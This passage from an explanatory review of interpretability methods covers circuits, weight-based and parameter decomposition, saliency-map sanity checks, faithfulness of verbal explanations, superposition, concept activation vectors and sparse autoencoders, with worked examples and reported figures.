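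The modes were also better for predicting the effects of removing units. Melander and colleagues picked the two modes most associated with the class "black widow" and removed 2% of the units, chosen from those with the highest weightings. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. Across ImageNet's classes, they could destroy accuracy on a class by removing fewer units when they trained the autoencoder on contributions than when they trained it on activations.

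The contrast was even greater in ViT-B, a vision transformer. In the activations that pass from one block of the network to the next, modes based on activations tracked the classes more closely than modes based on contributions. But in the second half of the network, removing the main units in the activation-based modes hurt other classes more than the class they tracked. Melander and colleagues suggest that these units oppose the class they represent. If so, the units that best indicate a class sometimes push the network's output away from it. Each measurement used only ten classes with ten pictures apiece, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

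ViT-B also shows a limit of completeness. Its blocks contain layers that information can bypass, so contributions within such a layer can't add up to the whole score. Removing one of these layers lowered accuracy by only about 10%.

CODEC can also trace a mode back to the pixels. Two modes associated with "violin" picked out features such as shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other things. Like the sofas in the cat photographs, hands may be useful evidence only because pictures of violins often show someone playing them.

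### Whether large weights are the important ones

Contributions have to be computed again for every input, but the weights stay the same, so it would be convenient if the largest weights were the ones that mattered. Engineers who shrink networks by deleting the smallest weights often assume this. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* tests the assumption on three image classifiers. In this paper, "neuron" means a single connection between units, so the results don't concern whole units.

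The researchers ranked the weights by size, then ranked them again by how much accuracy changed when each was set to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance. As we saw earlier, noise makes the second ranking unreliable in large networks. This would lower the overlap even if large weights were the most important, so the low overlap is not strong evidence against that assumption.

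Changing many weights at once gives a clearer result. Adding a small constant to the largest tenth of the weights in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points. Doing the same to a random tenth lowered it by 6 points, so large weights are important as a group.

In a third experiment, the researchers set a group of weights to zero and retrained the rest of the network for 20 epochs. Without the largest tenth of the weights, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50 stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. They recovered after losing any other tenth. When the researchers divided the largest tenth more finely, only removing a narrow band near the top 0.1% caused lasting damage, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other parts. The study gives no margins of error, and the researchers note that the failure to recover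 from losing the whole tenth may partly reflect a loss of capacity. Still, the experiment suggests that most large weights are replaceable.

Even a perfect ranking of the weights would not explain why the network gave a particular picture its label, because a large weight contributes nothing when the unit feeding it is inactive for that picture.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

Weights can be more informative when one already knows what the units at both ends respond to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies the image classifier InceptionV1 in this way. It calls a set of units and the weights that connect them a circuit.

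One circuit detects cars. In a convolutional network, the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The car detector has positive weights at the top of the grid from window detectors and at the bottom of the grid from wheel detectors, so it responds most to windows above wheels.

Examining a unit's incoming weights goes further than naming the unit after the pictures that activate it. Positive weights from detectors for pointed tips and fur would be evidence that h1 responds to ears, while positive weights from detectors for cushions and armrests would suggest that it responds to sofas. The wheels and windows also look like part of a reason, because someone asked why a picture shows a car might well mention them. But this interpretation depends on the earlier units being named correctly. If the "wheel detector" responds to anything round, the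 circuit computes something different from what the names describe.

Olah and colleagues tested their understanding of another circuit by rebuilding it. Units that detect curves have strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors for curves in the opposite direction. The researchers set all the weights of a new circuit by hand according to this rule, and its units behaved much like the originals. This is good evidence that they had found the main mechanism, though they say many smaller weights remain unexplained.

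The method is much harder to apply when units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads information about cars over units that mainly detect dogs. If two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues give no estimate of how much of InceptionV1 their circuits cover.

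### Training networks with readable weights

One response is to train networks whose weights are easier to read. In an ordinary layer, the non-linear function makes the effect of a weight depend on all the others. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use bilinear layers instead, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs:

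a = (w · x)(v · x)

With such a layer, one can rewrite the score for a class exactly as

score = λ₁(p₁ · x)² + λ₂(p₂ · x)² + …

where each p is a pattern and each λ is its strength, positive if the pattern supports the class and negative if it counts against it. Both come from the weights alone, without running a single picture through the network. For example, a pattern with 1 on one pixel and −1 on its neighbour gives (x₁ − x₂)², which is large when one pixel is bright and the other is dark. It is a simple edge detector.

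Pearce and colleagues trained small classifiers for handwritten digits and clothing. For the digit 5, the strongest supporting patterns matched its top stroke and its lower part. Only a few of the 512 patterns were strong, and keeping only a handful for each digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%. The patterns also showed that networks trained without added noise relied on bad evidence, namely a few stray pixels. The explanation is nearly complete, but these classifiers have only one bilinear layer. In a deeper network, the inputs to most layers would be activations that also need explaining.

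In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks when every unit outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

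In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The circuit needs only nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

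Another circuit determines whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this error, and so did similarly capable ordinary models. Predicting a new error is stronger evidence for their explanation than reproducing behaviour they had already seen.

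The researchers analysed only three tasks by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because their circuits looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines how many individual weights have a describable role, using weights sampled from two sparse and two ordinary models. It sets each weight to zero and has a language model write a rule describing where the predictions change. A rule passes if it applies to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovers at most 25%.

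On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the ordinary ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works. A rule that passes also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Decomposing the weights of an existing network

A bank that already uses SmartCredit can't explain last year's refusals by training a different network. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights of an existing network into simpler pieces. It treats the weights between two layers as a table of numbers, W, and rewrites it as a sum:

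W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the decomposed weights responds to one pattern of incoming activations, v, and adds one pattern, u, to the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three requirements: the pieces should add up to the original weights, the network should use as few of them as possible on each input, and each piece should be simple.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter test. If a piece is unnecessary for an input, removing it partly or completely should make no difference, whatever happens to the other unnecessary pieces. During training, an algorithm searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. The method produced about 10,000 active pieces from a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model needed an average of 205 of them for each word or symbol it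 processed.

How much of the model these pieces explain depends on the measure. Running the model with only the necessary pieces raised its prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after only about 12% of its training, so the increase is larger than it looks. The decomposition held up fairly well under a short search for damaging removals, but failed badly when the search ran eight times as long. Some of the supposedly unnecessary pieces must therefore matter in combination.

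A circuit can give the right answer while leaving out much of what produced that answer in the model. After the text `< u , v`, the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 55%. Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 14 pieces that predicts the bracket correctly when all the unnecessary pieces are turned down as far as the method allows, but fails completely when the algorithm chooses the removals. In a larger circuit, removing the pieces that carry the output of one attention layer left the probability at almost 100% under the first, easier test. Removing the same pieces from the actual model lowered it from 55% to 1.5%.

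The pieces can still be used to change a model. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece that was active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional training on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

Larger models may need a different method. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each piece to a feature of the activations and train the pieces to reproduce the output of one table of weights instead of the whole model's output. They tested whether the pieces were interpretable by showing a language model four texts that activated one piece and one text that activated a different piece, and asking it to find the odd one out. For pieces of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, the language model was right 62% of the time with their method and 20% of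 the time, the same as guessing, with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. The comparison used only one table of weights from each of three models, so it shows that individual pieces can be interpretable in a large model, but not how much of a whole decision they would explain.

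## Checking heatmaps and verbal explanations against the network

People who use a classifier seldom see the contributions of its hidden units. They are more likely to see a heatmap, which marks the parts of the input that supposedly mattered to the label, or a language model's written explanation of its answer. Both can be convincing even if they have little to do with what the network computed, so researchers have developed ways to check them against the network.

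### Making a heatmap

The simplest kind of heatmap shows, for each pixel of the input x, the gradient of a class's logit S:

heatmap = ∂S/∂x

If the three units of the example network were pixels, the heatmap for D would be (2, 0, −2) on every picture, because a weighted sum has the same gradient everywhere. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives (6, 0, −2) for a cat, the same numbers as the contributions calculated earlier. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline picture. Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner images by replacing negative gradients with zero at each unit as it works back from the logit to the pixels.

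Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight, which is the average gradient over the map's Z positions, then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one feature map has an activation of 4 at the top left of a picture and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 3 at the bottom right and a weight of −1. The totals are 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right, so the heatmap marks only the top left and omits the evidence against the class at the bottom right.

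Herdt and Otero Baguer point out in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) that heatmaps show where in an image a network responds, but not what it responds to. If a cat is resting its head on a cushion, we can't tell from a bright patch there whether h1 responds to ears or to sofas.

### Replacing the weights with random ones

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

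1. Make a heatmap for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
3. Make a new heatmap for the same picture and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until every weight is random.

With Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

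| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | passed |
| Grad-CAM | passed |
| Guided backpropagation | failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM (the product of the previous two) | failed |

Methods that multiply by the input are harder to judge. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random numbers and found that the result still looked like the picture. The outcome can also depend on whether the test compares absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counts for or against the class. The integrated gradients method failed the test on absolute values, but later work found that it passes when the signs are kept.

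In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about how pictures relate to classes, so it does no better than chance on new pictures. Yet some methods produced much the same heatmaps for it as for a network trained on the true labels.

The failing methods behaved like edge detectors, which are simple programs that outline objects in a picture without any training. Adebayo and colleagues show how this can happen in a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Each pixel affects nine results, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights for whichever of those nine are positive. Inside a uniform area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of positive and zero results, so their gradients are equal. At an edge,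 the pattern changes and so does the gradient. The heatmap therefore outlines the object even if the filter is random. People expect the evidence for "cat" to be along the cat's outline, so they may easily mistake the heatmap for an explanation.

### Objections to the test

A trained network and a random one may produce the same heatmap for a legitimate reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so both networks may respond to it. They designed tasks where the correct heatmap was known and should differ between networks. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.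 In another task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one.

Yona and Greenfeld present these results as example images, not measurements across many images. The examples still show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. They also make the test less useful for choosing between methods, because the plain gradient passed too.

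Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a different problem, which is that a heatmap can pass by being noisy. The test commonly measures similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two heatmaps A and B patch by patch. One of its two factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole index. A method that produced random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do well.

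Another problem is that the test randomizes the upper layers first. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it, so an accurate heatmap should leave that pixel blank however random the upper layers are. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. By a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, random weights would have at most about a 3% chance of giving the less active group the larger positive effect on the next unit.

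Randomising one layer hardly changes some networks. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a 34-layer ResNet, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been misleading.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with another check, which blurs the regions a heatmap scores highest and measures how far the class's probability falls. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on this check, but ranked below them in the randomization test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether random weights affect a heatmap, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. This leaves part of the original result intact. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and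 colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that every method they tested that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer two replacements for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces noise by averaging the heatmaps of 50 slightly altered copies of each picture before making the comparison. Gradient methods did worse on this version and guided backpropagation was barely affected, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in similarity between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. Either noise accounted for little of the difference or averaging didn't remove most of the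 noise.

Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and doesn't compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It sorts each heatmap's values into bins and computes their entropy, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Here pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. If the trained network's values are split equally between two bins and the random network's between four, the entropy doubles and the score is 1. The idea is that a random network's heatmap should contain less information and so look more disordered.

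Hedström and colleagues tried ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none of the heatmaps became as disordered as pure noise, even when every weight was random. This version of the test avoids the problem with the lower layers, but entropy ignores where the values are. A heatmap that moved from the cat to the sofa without changing its values would score zero, the same as one that hadn't moved.

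### Changing the heatmap but not the labels

A heatmap can also be too sensitive to the weights. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three ImageNet classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading heatmaps. For example, the heatmaps could highlight the edges of a picture regardless of what it showed. The networks stayed about as accurate as before, and the effect carried over to pictures they hadn't been trained on. The retraining worked against Grad-CAM, among other methods, so a method that passes the randomization test can still produce misleading heatmaps.

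For example, suppose someone alters the cat and dog network by adding 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel to both the cat logit and the dog logit. The difference D between the logits stays the same for every picture, and so do the labels and probabilities. But the gradient heatmap for the cat logit now has a value of about 100 at the corner pixel, which is probably far larger than its values elsewhere. A heatmap of D would expose this trick, because the two additions cancel out. Manipulation by retraining can be harder to detect, but retraining may also change how the network reaches its labels, in which case a different heatmap isn't entirely wrong.

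Even without tampering, some methods can't be used to answer the questions people want to ask. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) for methods that are linear and, like conductance, complete. Linearity means that if a network's output is a sum of parts, each input feature's contribution to the output is the sum of its contributions to the parts. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding an input feature over many combinations of the others.

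Suppose two credit networks use only income. Both give a score of 500 to someone with no income and 550 to Lucie, who earns €40,000. If the baseline is zero income, completeness requires income to account for the whole difference of 50 in both networks. But in the first, the score rises steadily with income, while in the second it peaks at €30,000 and is falling at €40,000. Lucie can't tell from the contribution of 50 whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, as it would in the first network, or lower it, as it would in the second.

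Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features and show that, for questions about how a network behaves near a given input, conclusions drawn from such contributions can be no better than random guesses. The theorems assume that the network could be any member of a fairly rich family of functions, an assumption neural networks easily meet. They describe the worst case, so they don't show that integrated gradients usually fails on real networks. They also don't cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient, which does show whether a small enough increase in a feature raises or lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network repeatedly to find out. Lucie's bank, for example, could enter a higher income and look at the new score.

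### Insertion and deletion scores

Insertion and deletion scores check a heatmap in a similar way, by running the network on altered pictures. To compute the deletion score, one replaces the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest with a neutral reference, such as a single colour, and records the probability of the class. One repeats this for several fractions q of the picture and averages the results. The insertion score is the same except that one replaces the lowest-ranked pixels:

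deletion = average over q of P(class | top fraction q replaced)

insertion = average over q of P(class | bottom fraction q replaced)

Suppose replacing the top 10%, 50% and 90% of the pixels lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The deletion score is the average, 0.25. If replacing the bottom 10%, 50% and 90% gives 0.95, 0.9 and 0.55, the insertion score is 0.8. A good heatmap should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. But the results depend on the reference, and Binder and colleagues caution that the altered pictures are partly implausible, so the network may process them in unusual ways.

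Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, examined how much this matters by searching directly for heatmaps with the best possible insertion scores. On ImageNet pictures with VGG16, a convolutional network, their search reached 0.729, while the best of 11 existing methods reached 0.487. But the heatmaps looked like noise. The search also marked regions as important in 93% to 98% of completely black pictures, which contain no evidence. A likely reason is that the pattern of kept and replaced pixels can itself form a picture that the network recognises.

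Zhang and Mcmillan then compared the network's activations on the altered pictures with those on the originals. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for the unrestricted search and 1.17 for the worst existing method. When they restricted the search by blocking steps that moved activations away from their original values, the difference fell to 0.55. The insertion score fell to 0.512, which was still slightly better than the existing methods' scores. Three of their four restricted versions marked almost nothing in black pictures. They argue that a heatmap can preserve the network's output while changing how the network reaches it, so a good explanation should keep the activations similar too.

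The experiment gives good reason to distrust insertion scores by themselves, but the case against using insertion and deletion scores together is weaker. The unrestricted heatmaps had the worst deletion scores of all 16 methods on ImageNet, so anyone who checked both scores would have noticed a problem. The activation results are also less clear on the second measure, cosine similarity, which ignores the activations' overall size. In ResNet-50, the unrestricted heatmaps kept the activations more similar to the originals than the gradient or integrated gradients did. And as h2 shows, activations can change a lot without a change in how the network reaches its label.

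### Explanations in words

Language models can classify a text and then explain the label in ordinary sentences. For example, a model might write that an article belongs under "business" because it discusses financial markets. Such an explanation is easier to understand than a heatmap, but the model writes it after giving the label, and the discussion of financial markets may not have influenced the label at all.

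Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, test this inside the model. They ask the model for a simple explanation of its answer, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, picks out the concepts that the explanation gives as reasons. For classification, these have to come from a fixed list for the task. They then find a direction for each concept by subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. To test a concept's influence on a label, they subtract more and more of its direction c from the activations h and fit a straight line to the probability of the label:

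h → h − λc, with λ between 0 and 1

P(label) = β₀ + β₁λ

If the model relied on the concept of financial markets, removing that concept's direction should make "business" less likely. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts in the explanation that are influential. The paper counts a concept as influential when β₁ is positive and statistically significant. Taken literally, this would count concepts whose removal makes the label more likely, so the sign is presumably meant to be reversed.

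They applied the method to news articles from AGNews, with classes such as "sport" and "business", and to contract clauses from Ledgar, with classes such as "amendments" and "terminations". The table gives the average faithfulness of the explanations for correct and incorrect labels.

| Model | News, correct | News, incorrect | Contracts, correct | Contracts, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
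| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

Explanations of correct labels scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, though often only slightly. Larger models did not consistently give more faithful explanations. For Gemma-2-27B on contracts, nearly half of the concepts in the explanations of correct labels had no detectable influence of the right kind.

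A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Any significant effect counts, however small, and 96% is impressive only if concepts that the explanations left out would pass the same test less often. The score doesn't penalise omissions either. If SmartCredit could generate explanations, and the one it gave Lucie cited only her low income, that explanation would score 100% as long as income had some influence, even if her taste in French film had mattered far more.

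Bhan and colleagues also tested questions that require two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden". They inserted activations from the first step into another prompt, where the model had to say what those activations represent. They counted an explanation that mentions Bergman as faithful if "Ingmar Bergman" appeared in at least one of the replies. For correct answers, between 48% and 69% of explanations passed, depending on the model.

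The correct intermediate answer was readable in only 48% to 65% of the cases where the final answer was right. The models may sometimes have gone directly from *Persona* to Sweden, or the method may have failed to read an intermediate answer that was present. This version of the test shows only that a concept can be decoded, so an explanation could also pass if the model represented Bergman but reached "Sweden" by another route.

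The same caution applies to an attempt by Bhan and colleagues to improve the explanations. They found a direction in the activations that partly separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and added it to the activations while the Gemma models answered two-step questions. By this test, 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations became faithful.

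## Concepts spread across many units

Bhan and colleagues removed a concept from a language model's activations by subtracting a direction, which is a list of numbers for how much to change each unit. This can change thousands of units at once. Network dissection and single-unit ablation test for concepts one unit at a time, so they work badly if a network spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. InceptionV1 seems to do this with cars and dogs. Researchers have a theory of why this happens and two main methods for finding the directions that correspond to concepts.

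### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network can store more features than it has units, which they call superposition. Suppose two units have to store whether a picture contains pointed ears, a sofa or wheels. Each feature gets its own pair of activations:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 1 | 0 |
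| Sofa | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, these are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. The units' activations can be negative because this small model applies no non-linear function to them. If a picture contains several features, the activations they produce add up. To read out a feature, one multiplies each unit's activation by the feature's number for that unit and adds the products.

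| Picture contains | Activations | Reading for ears | Reading for sofa | Reading for wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ears and a sofa | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 in the first row are interference, because the picture contains no sofa or wheels. Replacing negative readings with zero removes this interference, so the readings are correct when a picture contains only one feature. When it contains two, both of their readings are half of what they should be, and when it contains all three, the readings are the same as for an empty picture.

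The second unit is polysemantic. Its activation is high for sofas and low for wheels, and it doesn't respond to ears. Setting it to zero on a picture of a sofa leaves the activations (−0.5, 0), which give a reading of 0.25 each for sofas and wheels. Ablating this unit would damage two concepts and create false evidence for one of them.

Superposition is more worthwhile when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any of them have more than one. If each appears independently in half of all pictures, half of all pictures have at least two, and the readings will often be wrong.

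Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of varying importance in two units. When the features were always present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other can grow exponentially with the number of units.

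Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. In the small model, rotating all three arrows by the same angle would change what each unit responds to without affecting any reading, so the units have no special status. In most real layers, the non-linear function acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with units. Consistent with this, Bau and colleagues found that AlexNet's units matched far more concepts than random mixtures of those units did. Many units in the early layers of InceptionV1 also match a single feature, but such units seem to be rare in large language models.

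### Concept activation vectors

Someone who has pictures of a concept can look for its direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for this and called the direction a concept activation vector (CAV). To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", one takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
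2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped pictures.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how fast the zebra logit F rises as the activations h move along the CAV, v.
5. Count the share of zebra pictures for which it rises. This is the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs").

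The quantity in the fourth step is

sensitivity = ∇F(h) · v

where ∇F(h) is the list of gradients of F, one for each unit. The first three steps only train a probe, but the fourth checks whether the direction affects the output. In the example network, the weights of the three-unit cat probe were in the proportions 4, 4 and −2, which gives the direction (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) when scaled to length 1. The gradients of D are 2, 0 and −2, so the sensitivity is 4/3 + 0 + 2/3 = 2. A CAV along h2 alone would have a sensitivity of 0, although h2 separates cats from dogs perfectly.

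The TCAV score does not depend on the size of the sensitivity. A concept with a sensitivity of 0.02 on every picture gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a concept with a sensitivity of 2.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As one would expect, stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", and a company might want to know if its classifier relies on this kind of evidence.

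They also tested the method where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, then trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. A network that still did well on pictures without captions must have been using the image. For both classes they reported, cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely followed the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions. When 50 people tried to judge from heatmaps whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

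### How stable the directions are

The random pictures in the first step are a source of error, because a different set gives a different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a concept could score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, where 0.5 means no consistent effect. They proved that a CAV's variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and confirmed this in several image classifiers and in models of text and tables.

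The TCAV score often doesn't stabilise in the same way. Suppose a CAV in the example network should point exactly along h2, but the choice of random pictures tilts it slightly towards h1 or away from it. The sensitivity is then slightly positive on every picture in about half of the runs, giving a score of 1, and slightly negative on every picture in the rest, giving a score of 0. Using more random pictures reduces the tilt, but the score still jumps between 1 and 0. In real networks, the sign of the sensitivity varies between runs for pictures whose sensitivity is close to zero.

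Averaging the scores from several runs helps, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it. Kim and colleagues had already proposed this, typically with 500 runs, and also proposed discarding any concept whose average score does not differ significantly from 0.5.

Averaging CAVs over repeated runs can't correct a direction that represents the wrong thing. If most of the pictures chosen to show pointed ears were of cats on sofas, the CAV for "ears" would partly represent sofas. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement and found that it made the results for a skin cancer classifier impossible to interpret. They also found that a CAV can depend on where in the picture the concept appears, and that CAVs for the same concept in different layers don't have equivalent effects on the output.

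In the skin cancer case, choosing different pictures without the concept also substantially changed what a CAV meant. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that this choice is rather arbitrary, and that someone could manipulate a CAV to push the TCAV score towards 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues still consider CAVs useful, provided researchers test several layers and check how similar the directions for related concepts are.

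### Sparse autoencoders

A CAV can only find a concept that someone thought to collect pictures of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for directions without labels. An SAE takes a layer's activations h, computes a strength zⱼ for each feature in a large set, and tries to rebuild h from those strengths:

z = f(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Here f is a non-linear function that keeps the strengths from being negative, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and W, b, c and the directions are all learned. The first part of the loss is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second part penalises the total strength of the features, so most strengths are zero on any given input. Newer versions often replace this penalty with a limit on how many features can be active.

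*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's premise that an SAE should learn the directions the network uses if it rebuilds the activations from few features. Researchers used early SAEs to find features for DNA sequences and legal terms in small language models, and have since applied the method to models as large as GPT-4.

The two-unit example shows how the premise can fail. A picture with ears and a sofa produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). An SAE could rebuild them from the ears and sofa features, each with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It could also use a single feature for "ears and a sofa" that points along (0.5, 0.87), with a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. Both give the right activations, but the second has a lower loss, even though we built the network to store ears and sofas separately.

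Barez and colleagues explain that this ambiguity can arise when feature directions are far from perpendicular. The loss can also leave gaps in a feature, a problem researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to respond to "short" because a separate feature for that word includes part of the S feature's direction.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how often SAEs recover known features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, learned directions close to only 3 of the 3,200, although it accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations.

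When some features were common and others very rare, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% of them and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, chiefly the most common ones. All four still accounted for 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right. But TopK did well in the easier case, so the failure isn't inevitable. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those in real networks.

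### Random networks and random directions

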